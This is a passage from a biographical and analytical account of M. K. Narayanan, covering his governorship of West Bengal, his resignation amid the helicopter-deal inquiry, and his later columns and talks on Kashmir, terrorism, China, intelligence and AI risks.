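The president appoints each state's governor on the advice of the central cabinet. The governor is the state's constitutional head, while an elected chief minister runs its government. Under Article 163 of the Constitution, the governor acts on ministers' advice except where the Constitution leaves a matter to his discretion, and he has the final say on which matters those are. But Justice Raveendran, in *B.P. Singhal v. Union of India* (2010), cited the jurist H. M. Seervai's view that a governor must follow his ministers' advice in exercising the overwhelming part of his executive power.

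A governor's main independent function is to watch how the state is run and report to the central government. Such a report can lead Delhi to dismiss the state's ministers and govern directly, so politicians pay attention to a governor's opinion even when he cannot act on it. Governors also have some discretion over bills. In November 2025 the Supreme Court advised that a governor can return a bill to the legislature or refer it to the president without ministers' advice, according to Rediff's *Governor has discretion, not bound by ministers' advice on bills* (2025). Narayanan's known quarrels, however, were about public order and elections. On these he could ask questions, report to Delhi and speak in public, but he could not give the police orders.

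The Singhal case concerned the removal of governors. A governor normally serves five years but holds office "during the pleasure of the President", which in practice means for as long as the central cabinet wants. In July 2004 the new Congress-led coalition government, the United Progressive Alliance (UPA), removed the governors of four states. Narayanan had just joined that government as Special Adviser. Its Attorney General later argued in court that a government could dismiss a governor who was out of sync with its policies.

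Five judges rejected that argument on 7 May 2010, when Narayanan had been governor for less than four months. Raveendran, writing for the court, held that the central government may remove a governor at any time without a hearing or a stated reason, but that it must have a valid reason. Neither a change of government nor a loss of confidence in the governor is sufficient. This protection was limited because courts would assume that a removal was justified unless the governor first showed signs that it was arbitrary or in bad faith, which is hard to do when the government need not explain its decision.

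### The Left Front's last year

The Left Front, a coalition led by the Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), had governed West Bengal since 1977. The CPI(M) had broken with Singh over the nuclear deal, so its leaders had reason to be wary of Narayanan. Still, Chief Minister Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, his cabinet and the leader of the opposition attended Narayanan's swearing-in, The Hindu reported.

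The Left Front had clashed repeatedly with the previous governor, Gopalkrishna Gandhi, a grandson of Mahatma Gandhi. They differed over Singur, where the state had taken farmland for a car factory, and more seriously over Nandigram, where villagers had resisted a similar plan. In November 2007, as armed men retook villages in Nandigram, Gandhi issued a public statement, which Outlook printed as *'Enough Is Enough'*. He called the operation "totally unlawful and unacceptable" and listed the steps he had asked Bhattacharjee to take. In *Nandigram* (2007), the CPI(M) accepted that a governor could share his views with the state and central governments, but called the statement "surprising".

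In April 2010 Narayanan also stood in as Governor of neighbouring Sikkim while its governor was on leave, according to Rashtrapati Bhavan's *West Bengal Governor Gets Additional Charge Of Sikkim* (2010).

On 7 January 2011, gunmen firing from a house in the village of Netai, near Lalgarh, killed nine people. The house was allegedly a CPI(M) armed camp. In its *Lalgarh statement* (2011), the party blamed the "violent politics" of Maoists and the Trinamool Congress, the state's main opposition party. Narayanan responded to the killings the same day in a statement that NDTV published in full. Without naming a party, he called it "a day of sorrow and shame", listed nine other places where political clashes had occurred, and told the authorities to act against violence whatever the affiliations of the groups involved.

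He then summoned the state's chief secretary, home secretary and police chief. On 19 January he flew to Netai and then to Baghbinda, where Maoists had killed seven activists of the Forward Bloc, a party allied with the CPI(M). Rediff's *Bengal governor visits violence-hit areas* (2011) reports that he promised to send his findings to the central and state governments.

According to an order on Indian Kanoon, people petitioning the Calcutta High Court over the killings also relied on the statement, along with press reports and letters between Bhattacharjee and the central home minister, Chidambaram. The High Court ordered a CBI inquiry. The state objected, but the Supreme Court refused to halt the inquiry, according to Governance Now's *SC flak for WB for opposing CBI probe into Netai killings* (2011). It is impossible to tell how much Narayanan's words influenced the judges. His statement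 certainly suited the central government. Trinamool was then a partner in the UPA, and Chidambaram was demanding that Bhattacharjee come to Delhi to explain himself.

### "Some sort of goondaism"

Trinamool won the state election in May 2011, and its leader, Mamata Banerjee, became chief minister. Narayanan got on well with her at first. According to Makkar and Basak's *I have a file on you* (Business Standard, July 2014), he even advised journalists not to find fault with her government when it was being criticised over infant deaths and crimes against women.

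On 6 January 2013 Trinamool workers, allegedly led by former legislator Arabul Islam, attacked Abdur Rezzak Mollah, a 72-year-old CPI(M) legislator, in the Bhangar area outside Kolkata. Mollah went to hospital with injuries to his back, hips and knee. Two days later a crowd set fire to vehicles carrying CPI(M) supporters to a rally, and many people were injured in the fighting that followed, some by bullets. Several ministers defended Arabul Islam, according to Outlook's *Burning The Embers*.

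Reporters asked Narayanan about it at a public event on 9 January. Business Standard's *Some sort of goondaism going on* (2013) quotes his reply as "I think some sort of goondaism is going on here." Goondaism is an Indian English word for thuggery. He said there was clear evidence against the guilty and that the police had to be impartial.

Subrata Mukherjee, the minister for village councils, answered the next day. He said the governor should have called in officials and asked for a report before commenting, and that people would misread the remark because Narayanan was a "Congress-appointed constitutional head". He also told journalists that the government had shown the governor a yellow card and might show him a red one. Narayanan stood by his remark, saying "I speak the language of a governor", according to Business Standard's *Mamata government, governor on collision course* (2013).

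The head of the state's Congress party then warned that Delhi could show Banerjee's government a red card too. In a row with a governor, this sounded like a threat of direct rule. The government dropped Subrata Mukherjee as a spokesman, and Banerjee sent another minister to see Narayanan twice. By 12 January she and the governor were chatting amiably at a youth festival, according to Business Standard's *Mamata government afraid of being red-carded* (2013). Subrata Mukherjee stood by his criticism, but Outlook reports that he later said he had been "asked to" give a tough reply.

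His complaint about procedure had some merit. After Netai, Narayanan had issued a considered statement and then sent for officials. This time he made an offhand remark, and by mentioning "clear evidence" he came close to judging a case that was for the police and the courts to decide. But Trinamool was in a weak position to object to a governor speaking out, because it had enthusiastically backed Gandhi when he did so over Nandigram.

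The charge of partisanship is weaker. Embarrassing Banerjee helped Congress once Trinamool had left the UPA in September 2012, but Narayanan had condemned political violence in harsher language when the Left Front was in power. NDTV considered his intervention significant because people saw him as supportive of the administration. A month later, reporters asked Narayanan whether Firhad Hakim, a Trinamool minister accused of shielding people involved in another outbreak of violence, should be arrested or dismissed, and he said "No" (Business Standard, 2013).

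### An assault in Delhi and an apology at Presidency

In April 2013 the complaint came from the CPI(M). On 9 April, Banerjee and her finance minister, Amit Mitra, arrived at the Planning Commission in Delhi during a demonstration over the death of Sudipta Gupta, a student leader who had died in custody in Kolkata. Members of the CPI(M)'s student wing assaulted Mitra. Narayanan called this a "pre-meditated assault" without precedent in modern Indian history. He said that those responsible and their instigators had "forfeited their right to function within a democratic framework", and demanded a public apology from the CPI(M)'s Politburo, its leadership body.

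The party's general secretary protested to the president. In *Letter to President on West Bengal Governor's statement*, Karat (2013) asked how a governor in Kolkata could know that the attack was premeditated. He pointed out that the party had condemned it at once, and argued that Narayanan was encouraging people who were attacking CPI(M) offices across West Bengal. Karat had the better argument. A governor can condemn an assault, but Narayanan also suggested that opponents of the state government had lost their place in democratic politics, over an incident outside his state that the police were still investigating.

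The reprisals reached Presidency University in Kolkata, where alleged Trinamool supporters vandalised the campus. Narayanan was its chancellor, a title the governor holds at the state's universities by virtue of his office. The World Policy Conference biography counts 18 such universities, including Calcutta and Jadavpur. He went to the campus at short notice, apologised to the students and said that the vandals "should be treated like criminals", which upset many in the ruling party, according to Makkar and Basak. He had made this apology himself, although he had demanded one from a party for the assault in Delhi. Governance Now's *In apology to Presidency, too, Bengal gov bats for Trinamool* criticised his response and asked whether the vandals and their instigators, who might include ministers, had also forfeited their right to function in a democracy.

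### The village council elections

Narayanan was more careful in that year's dispute over elections to the panchayats, the state's local councils. The law required the government to consult the State Election Commission, but in March it announced polling in two phases without doing so. The commission expected violence and wanted three phases with 800 companies of central armed police, according to Down To Earth. Banerjee objected that the state had held earlier panchayat elections without central forces.

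This time he worked in private first, as Subrata Mukherjee had said a governor should. He heard Mukherjee's case in March and met the election commissioner, Mira Pandey, more than once. Business Standard's *Bengal Governor intervenes in panchayat poll issue* (2013) reported that he called Mukherjee in on 17 June, about two weeks before polling was due, to settle the differences. Mukherjee said that security forces were outside his department.

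Pandey took the matter to the Supreme Court on 26 June. The next day Narayanan publicly called this "a step in the right direction", according to India TV. After the elections went ahead in July, he wrote to Pandey praising her determination. One minister had accused her of plotting with the opposition, and Business Standard's *WB Governor praises Mira Pandey* (2013) lists other attacks on her. Narayanan's mediation had failed, and the courts had to settle the dispute. His public support for the commission was still unusual, because he was the formal head of the government it had taken to court.

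### Pressure from a new government

Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party won the 2014 general election, and his government took office on 26 May. Narayanan paid Modi a courtesy call on 7 June. In mid-June the central home secretary, Anil Goswami, began telephoning governors appointed under the UPA to suggest that they resign. Press reports listed Narayanan among them, but Business Standard's *Governors resist pressure to resign* (2014) says only that he was "said to be" one of those called.

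He would not confirm it. According to Deccan Herald, he told reporters, "I have not yet resigned," and said he was not obliged to say what he would do. Banerjee advised him not to give in. Other governors resisted and cited the Singhal ruling, according to Ajay Banerjee's *Pressure mounts but Governors dig in their heels* (2014).

Meanwhile, the CBI wanted to question Narayanan about a 36-billion-rupee contract for 12 helicopters to carry India's leaders. The original tender of 2002 required a helicopter that could fly at 6,000 metres. The model made by AgustaWestland, an Anglo-Italian firm, was not certified for that height, and trials left only one suitable helicopter, made by Eurocopter. According to an official account reposted by TaxTMI, Brajesh Mishra, then both NSA and the prime minister's principal secretary, objected in November 2003 that the requirements had produced a single bidder.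 According to Scroll.in, a meeting led by Narayanan on 1 March 2005 lowered the requirement to 4,500 metres. This allowed AgustaWestland to compete, and it won the contract in 2010.

The CBI alleged that the deal involved bribes. It opened a case against S. P. Tyagi, a former air force chief, and 13 others. Tyagi denied the allegation. The agency treated Narayanan only as a witness, and had hesitated to question a serving governor until the Attorney General gave his opinion, according to The News Minute (2014). On 27 June its officers questioned Narayanan for two hours, at his official residence by most accounts. The Assam Tribune reported that this was the first time the agency had questioned a sitting governor.

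In an April 2016 interview quoted in Business Standard's *Have no role in chopper deal*, Narayanan said that he had only carried out Mishra's decision to avoid a single vendor, that choosing the supplier was outside the NSA's brief, and that nobody from the company had approached him. He also said he had heard no talk of kickbacks before he left Delhi in 2010. In notes that came up in an Italian bribery trial, middlemen named him as an aide to the Congress leader Sonia Gandhi who might influence the deal. He told NDTV that what a middleman thought was "neither here nor there".

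The dates support him on Mishra. His distinction between setting the terms and choosing the supplier is less convincing, because the height requirement largely determined who could bid. The change also failed to achieve its aim. The state auditor, the CAG (2013), found that the purchase again ended with a single vendor. This criticism of the decision is not evidence that Narayanan acted corruptly.

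### Resignation

Narayanan resigned on 30 June 2014, three days after the CBI interviewed him and about seven months before his term was due to end. He was the fourth UPA-appointed governor to leave office. NDTV's report on the resignation mentions the interview and the government's wish to replace governors, but does not quote him giving a reason.

There is no public evidence that anyone arranged the CBI questioning to force Narayanan out, although the timing could suggest it and the questioning may have made it harder for him to hold out. The pressure on him had begun well before 27 June and might have been enough by itself. B. V. Wanchoo, Governor of Goa, who had attended the same 2005 meeting when he headed the prime minister's bodyguard, resigned on 4 July, the day the CBI questioned him. But Deccan Herald reported that Wanchoo was also believed to have had a call from Goswami, so either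 the call or the questioning could have led him to resign. Eight governors had resigned by late August, according to The Peninsula, and most of them had no connection to the helicopter case.

By resigning, Narayanan also gave up whatever protection the Singhal ruling offered, since it allowed courts to review a governor's dismissal and he had not been dismissed. In an earlier case that Raveendran discussed, the Supreme Court had doubted that a member of the public could challenge governors' resignations as forced when the governors themselves had not complained.

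The president accepted the resignation on 3 July and gave the Governor of Bihar temporary charge of the state. Banerjee refused to hold a farewell, saying she believed only in welcomes. Narayanan left for Chennai the next day, after Kolkata's mounted police gave him a guard of honour, according to Rediff's *WB Governor Narayanan demits office, leaves for Chennai* (2014).

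## Columnist and speaker on security after 2014

Narayanan was 80 when he left Kolkata, and most of his jobs had discouraged him from saying much in public. By May 2016 he was writing for the opinion pages of The Hindu, the Chennai newspaper. An October 2023 blog post, *Exponential Explosion of Digital Uncertainty*, said he had long been a featured writer there and recommended him to candidates for the civil service examination. He was still giving interviews on security in May 2025, at 91.

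In December 2011, while still governor, Narayanan spoke about terrorism at the World Policy Conference, an annual meeting on global governance. The conference lists him as a speaker at nine of its meetings between 2011 and 2023, and he spoke again in 2024. Its *Mayankote Kelath Narayanan* (2021) called him one of the finest minds "in the country" on national security, and by 2024 the phrase had changed to "across the world".

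He has been less forthcoming about his own past. When he left Delhi in 2010, a Deccan Herald columnist praised his discretion and compared him with B. N. Mullick, the IB chief he had worked under in the 1960s. Mullick revealed in a memoir that the IB had recovered a hair of the Prophet's beard that vanished from a shrine in Srinagar in 1963, but he did not explain how. The columnist wrote that Narayanan knew and had kept quiet. The conference's 2024 profile lists no book by him. ThePrint's *MK Narayanan* page lists only two recollections, his story of the note for Gorbachev and his reply to Saran about the Siachen meeting.

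Narayanan writes as someone who has seen secret files, but he seldom describes what was in them, so readers have to take much of his commentary on trust.

### A warning about Kashmir

In "Adrift in the valley", The Hindu's lead opinion article on 30 May 2016, Narayanan argued that Kashmir was sliding back towards disorder and that the government was in "denial mode". The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) then governed in Delhi and shared power in the state with a regional party. Narayanan put much of the blame on the BJP's campaign against Article 370, the constitutional provision that gave Jammu and Kashmir its autonomy. He predicted a "Hot Summer", with more infiltration from Pakistan and more attacks. As evidence, he cited longer gun battles with militants, which he attributed to Kashmiri families sheltering infiltrators as they had in the 1980s and 1990s. He added that the state had been on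 the brink before, and that "only deft handling" had saved it.

Three days later, the columnist Jaibans Singh (2016) quoted these passages in *MK Narayanan* to attack them. He asked why Kashmir had reached the brink in 2008, 2009 and 2010, on Narayanan's watch. He said infiltrators were less successful, local people were giving the security forces information, and the government had made no move against Article 370. He thought gun battles took longer because troops were taking more care to spare civilians and their homes. He accused Narayanan of repaying Congress for his career and asked whether he had visited Kashmir before writing.

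The point about 2008 and 2009 is fair. The 2010 protests began in the summer, months after Narayanan left the post of NSA. The alternative explanation for the longer gun battles is also reasonable, and neither man gave figures to settle the question. But events soon supported Narayanan's forecast. On 8 July 2016 security forces killed Burhan Wani, a popular young militant commander, and dozens of people died in the months of protest that followed. In September militants attacked an army base at Uri. Three years later the government ended the state's autonomy under Article 370.

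Narayanan's warning about the summer was therefore correct, though he may have been wrong about the cause. He had stressed infiltrators from Pakistan, while the protests were a local reaction to a local militant's death. Narayanan may have written the article for partisan reasons, as Jaibans Singh charged, but that does not affect whether the warning was sound.

### Terrorism as an idea, and Pakistan as its source

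At the World Policy Conference in November 2016, Narayanan traced global jihad to the war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s, which drew volunteers from across the Islamic world (Narayanan, 2016). With the attacks of September 2001 in the United States and November 2008 in Mumbai, he said, terrorists began to seek mass casualties and economic disruption more than attention for a cause. In his account, tensions inside al-Qaeda after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 produced the Islamic State, or ISIS, which differed from earlier groups because it held territory, proclaimed a caliphate and recruited over the internet.

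Narayanan's account oversimplifies parts of this history. ISIS grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, which had declared an Islamic state in Iraq in 2006, when bin Laden was alive. Narayanan also said that nobody had tried such online methods of self-radicalisation before, but al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had been publishing an English-language web magazine for would-be attackers since 2010.

His forecast was more accurate than his account of the past. He said that ISIS was "an idea" as much as an organisation, that defeat in Syria would not remove the conditions behind it, and that it would become an "ISIS 2.0" relying on lone attackers and the internet. The group lost its last Syrian territory in 2019, but its branches and sympathisers have remained active elsewhere. His warning that it would use the dark net, the hidden part of the internet, for cyber terrorism has proved less accurate, since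 the group has mainly used the internet to recruit and publicise itself.

He was vaguer about what to do. He said that drone strikes were "not the answer" and that governments had to defeat bad ideas with better ones but were failing to do so. He did not say what the better ideas were or who should spread them.

By 2025 he was talking about terrorism very differently. On 25 May, two weeks after India and Pakistan had ended four days of fighting, the Sunday Guardian published an interview with him, *India Should Have Split Pak Long Ago* (Mukherjee, 2025). Narayanan said India had made a serious mistake after the wars of 1965 and 1971 by not breaking up West Pakistan into "a set of principalities". He argued that Pakistan was essentially that already, given the insurgencies in two of its provinces, Balochistan and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. He said it was now difficult to defeat terrorism "without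 eliminating the terrorist state".

The two positions can be partly reconciled, since ISIS drew recruits from many countries, while groups such as Lashkar-e-Taiba, which attacked Mumbai when he was NSA, have operated from Pakistan. The historical claim is still doubtful. The 1965 war ended in a near-stalemate, so India was in no position to partition Pakistan. In 1971 India won decisively in the east, where Bangladesh became independent, but not in the west. Pakistan has since tested nuclear weapons, so talk of eliminating it carries risks that it did not carry in 1971.

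The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his 2016 account, in which global jihad emerged from a ruined Afghanistan. A Pakistan broken into weak principalities might have given militants more places to hide. The interview does fit his record in office, where he opposed the Siachen agreement partly on the grounds that Pakistan could not be trusted.

### A calmer view of China

Narayanan sounded less alarmed about China. In December 2024 he told the World Policy Conference that China's rise was perhaps the main challenge facing India, but that he did not expect open war in the near future. Narayanan (2024) described the two countries' quarrel as essentially one between civilisations. He thought China was a much worse threat to East and South-East Asia, and pointed to Taiwan, the danger of a conflict in Korea and China's claim to almost 90 per cent of the South China Sea.

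He supported the claim about war only by citing his long experience in geopolitics. That experience deserves some weight, since he had been India's representative in the boundary talks for five years. But he did not explain what a conflict of civilisations meant for a border dispute.

He was careless with the figures he used to praise India. He said that its population was probably the youngest in the world, with a median age of 25 or 26, but the median age in many African countries is below 20. He also said that its economy had overtaken Japan's and was second to China's. That was true within Asia after adjusting for price differences, but not yet at market exchange rates.

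He welcomed India's decision to join the Quad, a security dialogue with the United States, Japan and Australia, but insisted that it was not an alliance against China. He also wanted countries to coordinate their response to China's trade surplus, though he conceded that nobody had a solution ready. He discussed artificial intelligence only briefly, saying that most Asian countries, apart from a few such as India, Japan and Vietnam, might lack the skilled people to keep up with it, and that poorer ones faced AI-assisted cyber attacks, disinformation and autonomous weapons.

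### Who should brief the prime minister?

Narayanan was more specific about intelligence. In 2019 he moderated a panel at a conclave held by the Synergia Foundation, an Indian think tank. The speakers were Uzi Arad, a former Israeli national security adviser, and two former Indian agency chiefs, Hormis Tharakan of the Research and Analysis Wing and Rajiv Jain of the IB. The foundation's *Reimagining Intelligence* summarises the discussion.

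Narayanan began by defending the intelligence profession. He said that the last five per cent of the information was always the hardest to get, and that new technology had not changed this. He argued that it was easy to blame the agencies afterwards, but no two situations were alike. He said metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, could sometimes matter more than the content of a message.

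He then asked whether India was right to put an NSA between the agencies and the political leadership. He said the arrangement gave the NSA a tremendous role but reduced the prime minister's direct contact with the heads of the IB and the Research and Analysis Wing. An NSA would inevitably form his own views, he argued, and these would sometimes override the intelligence chief's when the NSA briefed the prime minister. Narayanan concluded that separating intelligence from policy might produce better results.

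The others disagreed about the remedy. Arad thought an NSA should bring intelligence and policy together, as long as he made sure political leaders heard what the agencies had to say. Jain valued the NSA's ability to coordinate several agencies and work with foreign services. Tharakan thought the NSA had too much to do and wanted the IB director to act as coordinator again.

This is Narayanan's most persuasive argument, because he explains how the distortion happens and had seen it from both sides. As director of the IB, he had met Rajiv Gandhi every morning. As NSA, he had by some accounts become the channel through which the agencies reported, and he had argued hard for his own policy at the Siachen meeting. He weakened the case slightly by saying that the system had merged the jobs of NSA and principal secretary to the prime minister. Brajesh Mishra had held both posts, but in 2019 different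 people held them.

Direct access has a poor record too, since it did not stop Rajiv Gandhi's agencies from pursuing conflicting aims in Sri Lanka. Narayanan's proposal would protect an intelligence chief's opinion from the NSA, but someone would still have to compare it with the other chiefs' opinions.

### Chairman of a cyber security company

For part of his time as a columnist, Narayanan was also executive chairman of CyQureX, a London-based company working in cyber security, one of the subjects he wrote about. LittleSis' *CyQureX* describes it as a joint venture, begun in 2017, between the Hinduja Group, a large Indian-founded conglomerate, and NJK Holding. According to Tech Mahindra, an Indian technology company which partnered with it in 2020, CyQureX sold a "software defined perimeter", which hides a network from unverified users and devices. Its customers included banks and engineering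 firms.

In the partnership announcement, Narayanan said he was "very excited" about the alliance and hoped it would use AI, blockchain and other new technology "to protect businesses, critical infrastructure and government". The conference profile of October 2021 still listed him as chairman. He resigned from CyQureX Securities UK Ltd on 30 June 2023, according to the company-data service Endole. *Company Overview for CYQUREX SECURITIES UK LTD*, from the UK company register Companies House, lists the firm as a holding company set up in April 2018.

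CyQureX therefore stood to gain if anything he wrote about cyber attacks while he was chairman worried readers, and they needed to know he held the job. That does not make his warnings false, and he had reason to take the danger seriously, having dealt with a suspected Chinese intrusion as NSA years before the company existed. His best-known article on digital threats appeared less than four months after he resigned, and the version republished by an American institute identifies him as the company's former chairman.

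### "The Explosion of Digital Uncertainty"

The Hindu published that article on 19 October 2023. The full text, in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Explosion of Digital Uncertainty*, shows how Narayanan argues about a subject outside his own experience.

He starts with digital infrastructure, which he describes as layers of machine intelligence, software written by people and unreliable hardware, connected by protocols that few people understand. He says this complexity "begets vulnerabilities". Most security engineers would agree, but he gives no example of an attack that exploited it.

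He then turns to "cognitive warfare", which he defines as the use of technology to change how people think without their noticing, in order to weaken institutions and manipulate the news. He ranks it with war at sea, in the air and in space. Again he names no campaign, country or victim, although as a former intelligence chief he must have known of several.

The article's only statistics are Narayanan's claims that almost a third of companies in advanced countries invest more in intangible assets than in physical ones, and that intangibles make up more than half the market value of the top 500 companies. He cites no source for either figure, and neither supports his conclusion that these companies are "directly at risk from AI". Intangible assets include patents, brands and software, and AI might damage some of them and add to the value of others. He argues more convincingly that moving data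 to the cloud and installing more sensors gives attackers more targets, but he gives no numbers to support his claim that the risk rises "in geometrical progression".

He then turns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. He expects it "sooner rather than later" because, he says, machines are now producing many of the advances in AI. That was an exaggeration in October 2023, but it has held up better than most of the article, since AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

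He predicts that AGI will take over human judgement and creativity, destroy jobs, widen inequality and make decisions that nobody can foresee or control. He calls it "far more disruptive and dangerous" than anything people have encountered. Seven years earlier, he had told the World Policy Conference that terrorism would be the defining threat for future generations. He does not compare the two threats and gives readers little help in deciding which deserves more money or attention.

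Some of his examples, such as fake content and imitated voices, do not concern AGI, since the ordinary AI of 2023 could already produce them. He also mentions street disorder in cities near technology centres, without naming the cities or showing that technology caused the disorder. Near the end he writes that "today, AGI seems to imitate forms of reasoning", although he has just described AGI as still to come.

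The best part of the article is about power. Narayanan expects a few places to control AGI, and fears a "digital colonialism" in which other countries export raw data and buy back the products foreign companies make from it. He compares this to the East India Company. The analogy is easy to follow, particularly for Indian readers, and has an economic basis, since most of the profit would go to whoever processes the data. He offers no trade figures, but the claim is specific enough to test.

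All this leads to what he calls a possible "Oppenheimer Moment", after the physicist who directed the building of the first atomic bomb. He means that scientists and governments are creating something whose power they do not yet understand. He considers restraining or even halting the most advanced work, but says only that it "may not be easy". His one recommendation is closer cooperation between states and technology companies, which he immediately calls "easier said than done". Like the talk on terrorism, the article spends nearly all its length on the danger rather than on what anyone should do about it.

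### Did AI blind Israel?

The article closes with the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, which had happened less than two weeks earlier. Narayanan reports that "some experts" blamed Israel's intelligence failure on relying too heavily on AI, and believed Hamas had hidden its intentions by distorting the information that reached Israeli AI systems. He does not name the experts, and nobody could have completed a serious investigation by then, though he does say only that this was "possibly the case".

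He draws his lesson without any such hedge, writing that too much dependence on AI could be as catastrophic as "locking the gates after the horse has bolted". The proverb is an odd choice, since it describes acting too late rather than trusting a machine too much. The Israel passage in particular caught readers' attention. The blog post that recommended him to examination candidates called it "shocking" and put the supposed link between the war and AI in a headline.

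The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that it had misread Hamas's intentions, underestimated its abilities and believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. Misleading data or too much faith in surveillance technology could have strengthened such a belief. But the main error was in human judgement, and the claim that Hamas fed false information to Israeli AI remains unsupported.

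Jain had made a more careful version of the point on Narayanan's panel in 2019. He said that AI made an analyst's work easier but could produce stereotyped results, so agencies still needed people who knew the field and understood what an adversary intended.
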